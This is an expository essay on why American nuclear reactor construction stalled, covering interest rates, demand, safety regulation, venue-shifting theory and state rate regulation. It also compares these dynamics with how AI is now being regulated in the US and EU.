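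The example exaggerates the real loss in one respect. Lenders charged 13% in 1980 partly because they expected inflation, which would let the utility repay them in dollars that bought less. But this didn't help a utility that needed cash immediately.

Some delays also came from utilities rather than regulators or protesters. When demand fell short, some utilities slowed construction because they did not need the electricity yet. Koomey and Hultman cite Victor Gilinsky, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, who argued in January 1980 that slower growth in demand was a major problem for such long and expensive projects. If a plant took twelve years to build, low demand may account for several of those years.

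Delays add substantially to the cost of recent nuclear projects but don't account for most of it. Dunning's *Construction delays make new nuclear power plants costlier than ever* reports an analysis in which delays accounted for 18% of the cost of nuclear plants since 2010.

### How much did safety rules add?

By 1980 reactors had become very expensive. NRRI (1980), a research institute that served state utility regulators, found that the cost of nuclear plants had risen by nearly 18% a year over the previous decade, which compounds to a fivefold increase. General inflation accounted for part of this. Coal plant costs also rose, partly because of new pollution rules, but more slowly. A December 1977 analysis in the magazine Rain cited a Harvard-MIT study in which nuclear costs rose two to three times as fast as coal costs.

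Charles Komanoff, an energy analyst who spoke at a huge anti-nuclear rally in Washington after Three Mile Island, made the best-known study of the period. Komanoff's *Power Plant Cost Escalation* (1981) compared the construction costs of nuclear and coal plants and looked for the engineering changes behind the increases and the causes of those changes. Komanoff also made the count of official guides that rose from 21 to 143. Pielke, who thinks policy made American reactors expensive, relies on that count and adds that the new requirements sometimes forced builders to tear out finished work. So an opponent of nuclear power supplied some of the best evidence for people who blame its regulators. The number of guides is a crude measure, though, because some would have cost a builder almost nothing and others a great deal.

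The physicist Bernard Cohen, who supported nuclear power, estimated in *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990) that tighter regulation had quadrupled the cost of a plant, beyond the effect of inflation. This is about the largest effect anyone has proposed. If it is right, regulation explains nearly all of the cost increase, and high interest rates and poor management only added to it.

The widest comparison of countries is a 2016 paper by Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus. They collected costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all those built worldwide, according to *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, a summary by the Breakthrough Institute, the pro-nuclear research group where two of them worked. They used the "overnight" cost, which is what a plant would cost if it were built overnight, with no interest to pay. Costs rose far more in the United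 States than elsewhere, and in South Korea they fell. The paper concludes that nuclear technology has no built-in tendency to become more expensive.

American overnight costs rose from roughly $1,000 per kilowatt in the 1960s to nearly $11,000 for some plants finished after Three Mile Island, in 2010 dollars. Pielke reports the paper's finding that reactors under construction at the time of the accident had a median cost 2.8 times that of reactors finished before it and took 2.2 times as long to build. Because the cost figures exclude interest, Pielke attributes the difference to redesign and rework.

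Part of that difference probably comes from how the two groups formed. Of the reactors that utilities began in 1970, for example, the ones that went smoothly were finished before the accident in March 1979. The troubled projects were still under construction, so they would have been in the expensive group whatever regulators did next. The comparison also can't explain why costs varied so much among plants under the same federal rules. The St. Lucie 2 reactor in Florida took six years to build and cost $3,100 per kilowatt, less than a third of the highest figures.

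Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, argue that the original paper hides one of the main risks of a decade-long construction project by leaving out interest. They say its French figures are too low, by €10 billion on overnight costs alone and by €33 billion with interest. They add that the South Korean figures, the only ones that fall over the modern period, come from the country's nuclear utility, and no independent body has audited them. They also argue that the early reactors that make the American trend look better were small demonstration plants or sold at fixed prices, so their costs are a poor guide to those of large modern ones.

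These are serious objections to the claim that reactors need not become expensive. They are weaker against the claim that Three Mile Island raised American reactor costs. Koomey and colleagues accept that claim and add that the accident also lengthened construction, which raised interest charges that the overnight figures leave out. They disagree about how much the accident mattered, since they think the industry's other troubles were already changing minds before 1979.

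In *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) first tested whether builders learned to cut costs through repetition. In many industries, the cost C of a product falls as total output x grows, following C ∝ x⁻ᵇ. The learning rate, 1 − 2⁻ᵇ, is the fraction by which the cost falls each time output doubles. For 107 American reactors, the rate was −115%, so each doubling of total capacity multiplied the cost by 2.15. Costs rose within all four standard designs they examined, and in three of them the first plant was the cheapest.

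They then divided the cost of one Westinghouse design into 61 items and compared 1976 with 1987. Indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings caused 72% of the increase. Pielke links this figure to regulatory reviews and changes the regulator demanded during construction. Those were among the causes, but so were poor preparation and low morale, and the 72% figure doesn't separate indirect costs by cause.

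To examine the causes more closely, Eash-Gates and colleagues studied the containment building, for which they had drawings. The cost of concrete in place is roughly the price of the material plus the cost of labour, which doubles if workers install half as much per hour at the same wage. Between 1976 and 1987 the building's design stayed the same, but workers' output fell by about 50% for concrete and 40% for steel. Workers' output across the construction industry fell by only about 14% over the period of the study. At nuclear sites, workers' output dropped sharply between 1979 and 1980, just after the Three Mile Island accident.

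New quality checks and resident inspectors slowed the work, and so did ordinary disorganisation. In interviews, workers said they were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mainly because they lacked tools or materials, had too little room, or had to wait for another crew. Eash-Gates and colleagues attribute about 30% of the increase in the building's cost to direct interference for safety.

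That 30% is the best available estimate of its kind, but it covers only one part of a plant, whose direct costs were 3% to 4% of the total. It also depends on judgements about what caused each change. Some of the remaining 70% was related to safety too, since designers changed the building partly to make it safer, and constant inspection may have lowered morale. The true share could therefore be well above 30%, but it is probably below Cohen's estimate because so many workers were waiting for tools.

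### Fear as the root of the costs

People who blame fear can accept that utilities cancelled reactors to save money, because they argue that fear made the reactors expensive. A general slump in demand should have hurt every kind of power station, but from 1972 to 1982 utilities cancelled 100 reactors and only 39 plants that burned coal, oil or gas. When utilities ordered those reactors, between 1967 and 1977, nuclear power looked like the cheapest source of steady electricity in most of the country. By 1982 the Energy Information Administration expected new reactors to have a clear advantage over coal only in New England and the South Atlantic states.

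Regulation is an obvious possible explanation for what happened to nuclear power in particular. After Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued no operating licences for ten months, and then required approved evacuation plans before it would license a plant. Companies faced these delays while paying some of the highest interest rates in American history. The Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* argues that costs soared for the roughly one-third of the fleet then under construction, and that the United States stopped building reactors as a result.

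Public fear was often not the only reason for new reactor rules. Utilities had moved quickly to much larger reactors, and running them revealed faults that nobody had foreseen. Regulators would have had to respond to some of these faults even without public protest. Koomey and Hultman similarly regard some of the rules introduced after Three Mile Island as a justified expense of making reactors safe. None of the cost studies separates rules made in response to real faults from rules made in response to public alarm, so nobody can calculate how much fear added to the cost of reactors.

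A few cancellations can be traced directly to politics. In 1976 California barred new reactor sites until the federal government had dealt with nuclear waste, and utilities then abandoned two plants with a total of four reactors. States refused certificates for six other reactors, but safety was not among the recorded reasons. The authorities doubted that customers needed the power from two of them, preferred a coal plant to another two, and were uncertain whether a co-owner would take part in the last two.

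### A boom that would have ended anyway

Those who blame economics have a good answer to the comparison with coal. A reactor took longer to build than a coal plant, cost 30% to 100% more, and had a less predictable final price. A company short of money and customers would cancel its reactors first even if nobody feared them.

They can also point to the industry's own mistakes. Koomey and Hultman describe companies that ordered ever larger reactors before they had experience with the smaller ones, and began construction with as little as 10% of the design complete. Costs and delays also grew in France, Germany and Britain, which had no accident like Three Mile Island in those years. The congressional Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) described a reactor in Washington State whose owner had spent $2.1 billion and finished 60% of it before stopping work indefinitely. The office called nuclear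 power an option that "no electric utility would seriously consider", though it noted that other reactors produced cheap and reliable electricity.

Even cheap reactors might not have found buyers. With reserves above 30%, most utilities needed no large plants of any kind. A sudden fall in the price of reactors in 1980 would have saved some projects and perhaps replaced some coal plants, but it probably would not have led to another forty orders. The Energy Information Administration thought many of the cancelled plants could have saved customers money, mainly by replacing oil and gas. That is an argument for finishing reactors already started, and it is strongest in places such as Florida that burned a lot of oil.

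Reactors lost first to coal and to surplus generating capacity. Natural gas mattered less in the 1970s than people sometimes suppose. In 1970 a nuclear executive told the *New York Times* that utilities would find gas "absolutely unavailable" in the long term. Gas became a serious competitor later, as did independent power companies, which a 1978 law allowed to sell electricity to utilities. Their investors bore the risk of overruns themselves, so they preferred plants that were quick and cheap to build.

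### The revival of the 2000s

In the 2000s American companies tried again to build reactors, and this time the regulator approved their plans. *Nuclear may have had bigger problems than over-regulation* (transhumanist_atom_understander, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed fourteen reactors for construction. Companies finished two of them. If permission had been the main obstacle, they should have finished many more.

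Companies started building only four of the fourteen licensed reactors. Two were at the V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina, whose owners abandoned them in 2017 after spending $9 billion. The other two, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, had large government loans, and their cost rose from a first estimate of $14 billion to about $35 billion. The companies that held the other ten licences never began construction.

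The 2008 recession had stopped growth in electricity use, and new drilling methods had made gas abundant. The LessWrong post gives more weight to the recession, because a company that expects no new demand has no reason to build a reactor even if gas is expensive. Gallup found no majority against nuclear energy until 2016, so public opinion was not especially hostile. Fear played some part, since the Fukushima accident in 2011 made it politically harder for the Obama administration to offer the industry more help.

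Existing reactors ran into similar trouble, although their construction had been paid for long ago. Physics Today reports that the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island closed in September 2019, though its licence ran until 2034. The magazine also cites a 2021 government forecast that further closures would shrink the fleet by 2050, and gives cheap gas and slow growth in demand among the reasons. Americans have become more supportive of nuclear power since the reactor closed, but its planned restart depends on the contract with Microsoft.

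The failed revival is good evidence that a licence isn't enough to get a reactor built. Regulation may still have contributed to the failure, because the licensed designs had to meet requirements that had built up over forty years. The thirty-year gap in construction had also left the country with few experienced workers or suppliers. Pielke, drawing on a Department of Energy report, describes components at Vogtle that failed between 40% and 80% of their tests, modules that arrived late and incomplete, and engineering that was unfinished when construction began. If fear helped to cause the gap, it also contributed to these problems.

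Komanoff, who now supports building reactors, blames the company. *Beyond Vogtle*, Komanoff's September 2026 paper with James Boucher, describes Georgia Power as a serially incompetent manager that had already bungled the site's first two reactors in the 1980s. The paper predicts that future American reactors will cost an average of $8,200 per kilowatt or less, excluding interest. It calls this half of what Vogtle cost, but Pielke's figure for Vogtle is $10,800 without interest, which would make the saving closer to a quarter. Even a large saving might not attract private money. The free-market Cato Institute examined a case in which reactors cost 65% less than Vogtle, and found that investors would still choose them only if gas prices were high.

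### What ended the American boom

Economics better explains why utilities stopped ordering reactors in 1974 and 1975. Capital became scarce and expensive in those years, and electricity demand fell short of forecasts soon after utilities had placed record orders. The Three Mile Island accident had not yet happened, and most of the public did not yet oppose nuclear power. Fear explains more of what followed. It contributed to the rules that made half-built plants slower and more expensive to finish after 1979, when utilities were no longer ordering new ones, and probably to some cancellations that a richer industry would have avoided.

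How much fear mattered before 1975 is still uncertain. Court cases and new rules had begun to raise costs by then, and investors may have been wary of utilities partly because of their reactors. National figures can't isolate the effect of fear, because regulation, inflation, interest rates and reactor size all rose together. Koomey and Hultman suggested comparing construction times with the growth of demand in each state. If construction slowed most where demand grew slowest, utilities were probably choosing to wait, but if it slowed equally in fast-growing states, regulators and opponents would be the likelier cause.

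## What changes when a dispute moves to another institution?

Between 1971 and 1975, opponents of American reactors won a major court case, stricter safety rules and the break-up of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). They had taken their case to courts, states and congressional committees that had previously left nuclear power to others. Majority support doesn't explain their success, since polls later in the decade still showed more Americans for new reactors than against them. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones studied moves of this kind in a 1991 article and in their 1993 book, *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*, and built a general theory of policy change from them.

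### How a closed arrangement breaks open

The theory starts from the limited attention of Congress and the president, who can deal with only a few prominent issues at a time. They leave the rest to policy subsystems, the small groups of agencies, legislators and firms that normally make policy on a subject with little outside attention. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006) explain in *Essays on Policy Dynamics* that this lets government handle thousands of subjects at once, but that each policy changes slowly, through bargains among the interests already involved.

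Baumgartner and Jones call a subsystem dominated by a single interest a policy monopoly. It depends on an institution with authority over the subject and on a favourable policy image, meaning how people commonly describe an issue and feel about it. Nuclear power had both in the 1950s. The AEC had the authority, and people associated reactors with economic progress and technical expertise. A technical image protects a monopoly well because outsiders doubt they are qualified to interfere. Cairney (2011), in *Punctuated Equilibrium*, adds that insiders who lose an argument usually keep quiet, since taking the complaint elsewhere would bring in new people and dilute their influence.

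People outside the monopoly have no such reason for restraint. They can look for another venue, meaning any institution with authority to decide the issue, such as a court, a state or a different committee. This venue shifting involves a lot of trial and error. It can work because institutions ask different questions. An agency may have asked only whether a plant is safe enough to license, while a court may ask whether the agency followed the law and a state energy commission may ask what the plant will cost.

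If critics can also make people see the technology as dangerous, institutions that used to stay away have a reason to claim authority over it. Their hearings and rulings attract press coverage, which spreads the new image and draws in more institutions. Baumgartner and colleagues call this positive feedback, because each change makes the next one more likely. They compare it to dropping sand slowly on a pile, where grains of the same size cause mostly small landslides but also a few huge ones. A large change in policy can likewise have a small cause.

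The newcomers then rewrite the rules and set up new institutions, which usually outlast the public's interest. The 1991 article called this "subsystem collapse". Baumgartner and Jones, quoted in Hudson's blog post *Subsystem collapse*, define it as a reorganisation that lets interests "not generally supportive of the involved industry" into policymaking in critical ways, and add that there are degrees of collapse. The term describes who takes part in decisions, so an industry can survive the collapse of its subsystem and even keep growing.

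### What Baumgartner and Jones measured

In *The Politics of Disequilibrium*, the proposal for their book, Baumgartner and Jones (1991) describe how they followed eight subjects, including nuclear power, pesticides, smoking and child abuse, over much of the twentieth century. They coded entries from the *Readers' Guide*, an index of magazine articles, and from the *New York Times*, and used an index of congressional publications. They also collected share prices, regulatory data and "reality checks", their term for separate measures of the problem each policy was supposed to solve. They needed these measures to tell whether policy changed because the problem had grown worse or because people had begun to see it differently.

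According to Cairney, the dispute over nuclear power began with experts. From the late 1960s, some nuclear scientists joined environmentalists and local activists in questioning the safety of reactors, and opponents raised these doubts at public licensing hearings. By the 1970s, press attention had risen and negative articles were beginning to outnumber positive ones. More congressional committees took up nuclear power and became more critical of it. Courts, states and local governments then became involved. Nuclear power's public image had already changed before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, which entrenched the new image.

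The polls that Rosa reviewed did not show a stable majority against new reactors until after Chernobyl, when the old nuclear subsystem had been gone for nearly ten years. So the government did not simply respond to a frightened public.

The evidence for the theory is weaker on causes than on timing. Baumgartner and Jones compared trends over time and described their analysis as simple. In a similar case, the growth of federal crime policy in the late 1960s, Baumgartner and colleagues found that press coverage, public concern and congressional hearings rose together, and they could not say which was the main cause. A later test, *Point Predictions and the Punctuated Equilibrium Theory*, linked decisive changes in the American nuclear budget to attention from Congress and the president. This supports the theory for spending, but not necessarily for safety rules.

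### The committee at the centre

The AEC's most important ally was the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress created in 1946 with eighteen members from both houses. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, written when Congress was considering the committee as a model for overseeing intelligence, reports that all bills on civilian or military nuclear matters went to it. It is the only permanent joint committee of modern times that could write legislation. The House and Senate therefore received the same nuclear bill from the start, instead of the competing versions they would normally have had.

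The AEC also had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", and the committee could see restricted data that no other committee in Congress could. From 1951 the AEC had to submit certain decisions to the committee and wait thirty days, which gave the committee a chance to block them. It rarely needed to, because the two bodies usually worked out policy together in advance. Representative Craig Hosmer, a member of the committee, complained in 1960 that nobody quite knew which decisions belonged to the committee and which to the AEC.

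A 1961 study of the Joint Committee concluded that the country would almost certainly have invested much less in atomic energy if Congress had used ordinary committees. That conclusion is speculative but plausible. Members of Congress who worried about reactors had no other committee to turn to, and few members knew enough about the subject to challenge the Joint Committee's advice.

Critics sometimes won under this arrangement. In the 1960s utilities dropped plans for reactors at Bodega Bay in California and Ravenswood in New York City after the AEC's staff indicated that they were unlikely to approve them. *Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (Benson, 2022), a statistical study of reactor licensing, reports that these disputes left opponents more suspicious of the AEC, which they thought was secretive and too ready to play down safety concerns. The disputes also left behind organisations that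 could oppose later plants.

### The Calvert Cliffs ruling

The court case that changed reactor licensing was based on a general environmental law. The National Environmental Policy Act, passed by Congress in 1969, required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their decisions. Local opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland argued that the Atomic Energy Commission's licensing procedure did not comply, and in July 1971 a federal appeals court agreed. It required the commission to write its own environmental study for each plant, instead of relying on the utility's reports and other agencies' reviews, and to consider more than radiation.

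The AEC could have appealed, and a few years earlier it probably would have. But in August President Nixon appointed a new chairman, James Schlesinger, an economist who wanted to carry out the president's environmental policy. Schlesinger helped persuade the AEC to accept the ruling. In October he told the industry not to expect the AEC to fight its "political, social and commercial battles". The court's decision had such a large effect partly because the agency's leadership changed at about the same time, for unrelated reasons.

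Licensing then came to a halt for about eighteen months while the AEC changed its procedures. Benson calculated how long the AEC and its successor took to review applications for construction permits:

| Timing of the application | Average review |
|---|---|
| Permit issued before the ruling | 14 months |
| Application under review at the time of the ruling | 40 months |
| Application made after the ruling | 33 months |

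The table exaggerates the effect of the ruling. Reviews were already getting longer in the late 1960s, and Benson warns against attributing the whole increase to the court. Reviews for operating licences also kept getting longer through the 1970s, long after the AEC had learned to write environmental studies, so something besides the new paperwork was slowing them down.

### Losing the argument and gaining the delay

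One reason is that opponents had begun to take part in most licensing cases. Benson cites a 1973 estimate that formal objections to permits and licences became "more the rule than the exception" from about 1968.

People who objected to construction permits usually lost, but the cases in which they objected took much longer. In a 1979 study that Benson describes, Linda Cohen examined objections raised at permit hearings. Officials rejected or set aside 89 of the 103 objections about the substance of a project, and upheld only four that Cohen classed as major. She compared cases from the same year to account for the general slowdown. Objections about preventing or containing accidents were associated with an extra 11.2 months, and objections under the environmental law with an extra 6.4 months. Procedural objections made no detectable difference.

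Cohen concluded that reactors were delayed mainly by the regulators' own uncertainty about safety, not by opponents' legal tricks. Opponents' objections gave regulators reason to examine that uncertainty. This explanation fits the finding that procedural objections had no effect. But plants with real safety problems may have both attracted more objections and taken longer to review, in which case the objections may have added less time than the figures suggest.

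Benson is one of the few researchers to have tested whether the delays made reactors safer. Reactors that waited longer for an operating licence later reported fewer minor safety incidents. A 1% longer review was associated with about 0.4% fewer incidents a month, after controlling for the reactor's age, design and other factors. Benson cautions that this does not prove the reviews caused the improvement. If they did, the delays both hindered construction and improved safety, so people who wanted either outcome had reason to support them.

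The AEC lost more authority in another set of hearings, which it opened in January 1972 after the Union of Concerned Scientists questioned whether emergency cooling systems would work in an accident. The hearings produced more than 20,000 pages of testimony over eighteen months. Three states, an alliance of sixty campaign groups, the utilities and the four main reactor manufacturers took part. Opponents accused the AEC of intimidating staff who had doubts about the cooling systems, and the national press followed the story. The AEC eventually adopted new cooling standards and, unusually for such a major requirement, applied them to reactors it had already licensed.

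### The end of the old arrangement

In 1974 Congress abolished the AEC and split its work, giving safety to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the development of nuclear technology to a separate energy research agency. This removed the conflict of interest that critics had complained about for years, but it did not put opponents of nuclear power in charge. The two reactors at Calvert Cliffs eventually received their licences, and the NRC went on licensing others.

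The Joint Committee lasted a little longer. Some of its members began to worry about reactor safety in the early 1970s. In 1973 the AEC's chair, Dixy Lee Ray, reorganised its staff without waiting for the committee's approval, and the divided committee did not stop her. The following year the House gave its Interior Committee oversight of civilian nuclear power as well. In 1976 the campaign group Common Cause called the Joint Committee a "huckster" for the industry, and several of its veteran members retired or lost their seats in that year's elections. The House took away most of the committee's power in January 1977, and Congress abolished it that August. Under the U.S. Code's *Joint Committee on Atomic Energy abolished*, any mention of it in older laws now refers to whichever committees have authority over the subject, so the industry had to deal with several committees instead of one.

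However, the boom in reactor orders was long over by the time the Joint Committee was abolished in August 1977, so the committee's end can't have caused the fall in orders. The fall may instead have helped end the committee, because a committee that promotes an industry has more support in Congress when the industry is growing than when utilities are cancelling plants.

### California finds an argument that works

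States had a harder time than the courts gaining authority over reactors. When Minnesota set its own limits on radioactive releases, it lost in court because federal law already controlled radiation safety. In 1976 California instead barred its energy commission from approving new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a proven way to dispose of nuclear waste permanently.

California defended this as an economic measure. Reactors keep their used fuel in pools of water designed for short-term storage, because the industry had expected to reprocess the fuel. If the pools filled up and the fuel had nowhere to go, a reactor would have to shut down, and customers would be left paying for a plant that produced nothing. The utilities Pacific Gas & Electric and Southern California Edison sued in 1978, winning in the district court but losing on appeal.

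The U.S. Supreme Court ended the dispute in *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), when all nine justices voted to let the moratorium stand. The federal government had urged them to strike it down, while about thirty states had supported California. The Court explained that Congress had given the federal government control over nuclear safety but left the states their traditional control over whether they needed a power station, what kind it should be and what customers would pay. It accepted California's "avowed economic rather than safety purpose", which put the law within the states' authority. It also reasoned that an NRC licence permits a company to build a reactor but does not require it to, so a utility could obey both governments by not building.

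The Court did not look closely at California's motives. Many of the moratorium's supporters surely feared radioactive waste more than idle power stations, and the same facts about waste supported both concerns. Tarlock (1983), a law professor, approved of the outcome but criticised the Court for giving so little guidance on when federal law overrides state law. In practice, states had learned that they could block a reactor if they gave a reason the courts would accept.

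California's laws on new reactors are the clearest American case of venue shifting leading to something close to a ban. They had a practical effect, since the district court found that two utilities would revive their plans for new reactors if it struck the laws down. But the laws did nothing for the safety of the reactors California already had, because safety was the one subject the state could not regulate.

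### What the theory leaves out

Baumgartner and Jones explain well how opponents gained access to decisions about American reactors, but are less helpful on why companies stopped building them. The boom in orders had already ended before the accident at Three Mile Island, largely for economic reasons that had little to do with nuclear power's image or who regulated it. In Cairney's summary of their account, however, the new image and the accident lead directly to a loss of confidence among private companies.

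*Nuclear Energy* (2006), a working paper on fifty years of British nuclear policy from the Norwegian climate research institute CICERO, makes a similar criticism. It found some support for the theory in Britain, but also found that the theory did not account well for outside events, international influences, and social norms and cultural values. These gaps are serious for a theory of nuclear power, because an oil crisis in the Middle East or a reactor explosion in Ukraine could change energy policy in many countries at once.

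The theory may also fit the United States better than other countries. The United States has an unusual number of venues because it divides power between Congress, the president, the courts and fifty states. Baumgartner, Green-Pedersen and Jones, in *Comparative Studies of Policy Agendas*, acknowledge that some scholars doubt whether venue shifting is possible in countries with a single strong government, and that political parties matter more in parliamentary systems. They reply that every government has limited attention, and that budgets in other countries show the same pattern of long stability and occasional large jumps. This is good evidence for the theory's claims about attention, but it doesn't show that opponents of nuclear reactors in France could have taken their case to another institution.

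### AI had no Joint Committee

The theory fits AI less well, because AI never had a closed subsystem like the one for nuclear power. When ChatGPT made AI a major public issue at the end of 2022, no federal agency licensed AI models, no congressional committee had sole authority over them, and no law gave some legislators information that it withheld from the rest. The companies made most of the decisions.

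AI policy came closest to a closed arrangement in 2023. Leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in July, and in September senators began holding private forums where technology executives were prominent. Neither gave anyone the power to keep other institutions out, and states were soon writing their own bills.

Critics of AI had no monopoly to break, which in one respect made their task harder. The opponents at Calvert Cliffs could go to court because an agency was neglecting its legal duties. No federal agency had a duty to make frontier models safe, so critics of AI had nobody to sue for failing to do it. They had to persuade a legislature to pass a new law, or find an old one broad enough to cover AI.

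Every state has a consumer protection law, and its attorney general can use it against an AI company without waiting for the legislature. In January 2026 Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI, which offers chatbot companions, and accused it of endangering children. Families had already sued the company over deaths they linked to its chatbots. Consumer law is a general law that gives critics a way into court, roughly as environmental law did in the Calvert Cliffs case. But it works best after someone has been harmed and is poorly suited to a danger that has not yet appeared.

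### The first laws on frontier models

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill for frontier AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected that it singled out the most expensive models even if they weren't used for anything risky, and that it could give the public a false sense of security.

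A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53. Large developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and follow them. They must report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and may not punish employees who report safety concerns. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. SB 53 is binding, but it is much weaker than reactor licensing because it sets no minimum level of safety and does not require a company to get permission before it trains or releases a model.

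New York's RAISE Act followed a similar path. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law, which contains no such prohibition. In both states, a majority of legislators supported stronger rules than the governor would accept. Companies that had lost in the legislature could take the dispute to the governor.

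Colorado's law, which the governor signed in May 2024, addresses a different worry, that AI systems will discriminate against people in decisions about jobs, housing, loans and similar matters. It was supposed to take effect in February 2026, but legislators postponed it to the end of June that year, so nobody had to comply for more than two years after the signing.

The spread of AI laws from California to New York looks like the positive feedback that Baumgartner and Jones described, since California's law made New York's easier to pass. But New York's law came to resemble California's partly by becoming weaker. Nuclear regulation instead became stricter in the early 1970s, when each new institution tended to add requirements.

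The European Union has gone further. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, as a law about risky uses of AI. Negotiators later added general-purpose models. France, Germany and Italy argued for leaving those models to self-regulation but got only part of what they wanted. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft, and the Commission can fine them up to 3% of their worldwide revenue. Baumgartner and colleagues had observed years earlier that the EU gave European campaigners new venues to exploit; it also gives companies and governments new venues. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses, which were due in August 2026, to as late as December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

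These are the start dates of the main rules that affect developers of frontier models:

| Rule | Start date |
|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose models | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 |

In December 2026, a developer in California has state duties to publish and report, and European duties if it offers its models in Europe. New York's rules take effect a few weeks later. All three sets of rules are about safety, and none bans frontier models or requires a licence to build one.

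### The attempt to create a single venue

AI companies have complained that they can't follow fifty different sets of state rules, and their allies in Washington have tried to override those rules through federal pre-emption. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Forty state attorneys general, from both parties, objected. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

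Fear of catastrophe was only one reason for that vote. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who helped defeat the provision, wanted to keep state laws that protected children and musicians. Others objected to Congress taking power from the states. People with very different worries about AI, or few worries at all, could unite to defend the states' authority.

Supporters of pre-emption tried to add it to a defence bill later that year and failed. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order in which he criticised Colorado's law by name and told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself; that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. Efforts in Congress continued in June 2026 with a draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts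 Democrat.

Nuclear history suggests that a federal law could give AI something like the closed subsystem it has so far lacked. Federal control of radiation safety protected the AEC from Minnesota and would have protected it from other states too. If Congress reserved the safety of AI models to a federal agency with weak powers, or with a duty to promote the industry, critics would lose the venues where they have had the most success and would have to turn to an agency that might not listen to them. A strong federal agency, however, could impose tougher rules than any state has.

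The outcome would also depend on which powers Congress left to the states. California could stop new reactors because federal law had left it in control of the economics of electricity. In his order, Trump asked for a national law that would leave in place state rules on child safety and most state authority over data centres. If Congress followed that plan, a state worried about powerful AI might be unable to regulate the models but could still refuse sites for the data centres that run them.

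## Can electricity prices and local permits stop what safety rules do not?

American states could not regulate the safety of a reactor, but most of them decided what its owner could charge for electricity. A utility with every federal permit still needed money to finish its plant, and a state could refuse to let it collect that money from customers. Local governments also had some power after 1980, because new federal rules required evacuation plans that a utility could hardly carry out without the county's police.

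### How a state sets the price

An electric utility usually has no local competitor, since nobody wants two sets of wires down every street. Left alone, it could overcharge. A state commission therefore works out how much money the company may collect in a year and sets prices to bring in roughly that amount. This is rate regulation, and the usual formula is:

allowed revenue = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (rate of return × rate base)

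The company makes no profit on operating costs such as fuel, wages and repairs. Depreciation repays investors for the plant in instalments over its life. The rate base is the money they have put in and not yet got back, and the return on it covers interest to lenders and profit to shareholders.

Suppose a utility with a million customers finishes a $4 billion reactor, and the commission allows a 10% return. That return adds $400 million to bills in the first year, or $400 per customer. Depreciating the plant evenly over 40 years adds another $100 million a year, so the average customer pays $500 more in the first year, plus a share of the plant's wages and taxes and minus whatever the company saves on coal or oil. The charge shrinks as investors get their money back, so customers pay most at the start. People in the industry called this initial jump "rate shock".

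Suppose the commission decides that the company wasted $1.5 billion of the $4 billion and leaves that part out of the rate base. Each year, the company loses $150 million in return and $37.5 million in depreciation. It has already spent the $1.5 billion and will never recover it, so it has to write it off. If lenders supplied half of the original $4 billion, shareholders supplied the other $2 billion. The company still owes its lenders in full, so the write-off wipes out three quarters of the shareholders' money.

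The same formula makes utilities keen to build in good times, because each dollar added to the rate base increases profit as long as the allowed return is higher than the cost of raising the money.

### Unfinished, wasteful and unneeded plants

A reactor could take more than ten years to build, so commissions had to decide when customers should start paying for it. Some commissions put "construction work in progress" into the rate base. In the example above, once the company had spent $2 billion, customers would pay $200 million a year for a plant that was not yet producing electricity. Other commissions made customers wait until the plant was running, and let the company add its financing costs to the final price. In the meantime, the company reported income it had not received and borrowed more to pay its lenders.

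Utilities argued that early payment kept interest from building up and spared customers a sudden rise in their bills. Opponents replied that some customers would move away or die before the plant opened, and that customers would get no refund if it never opened. Both arguments are sound. Early payment makes a successful plant cheaper, but it moves the risk of a failed one from shareholders to customers.

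When a plant was finished or abandoned, a commission could hold a prudence review to examine whether managers had spent money reasonably given what they knew at the time. The review focused on decisions, such as keeping a bad contractor or starting a second reactor, more than on the plant itself. Some commissions also asked whether a plant was "used and useful", meaning whether customers were benefiting from it. A utility that ordered a reactor in 1973 based on a reasonable demand forecast could pass the prudence review but fail the "used and useful" test in 1985 because nobody needed the electricity.

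Supporters of the "used and useful" test pointed out that an ordinary company can't bill people for a factory it turns out not to need. Utilities thought it unfair to punish managers in hindsight for decisions that had been sensible at the time. A practical objection is that investors who expect to lose money on unneeded plants will demand a higher return, which customers then pay.

During the 1980s state commissions disallowed well over $10 billion of spending on nuclear plants. The total depends on whether it includes negotiated settlements. One of the largest settlements covered the Diablo Canyon plant in California. A lawyer for the state commission expected the plant's owner to recover only about $3.5 billion of the $5.5 billion it had spent (Los Angeles Times, 1989).

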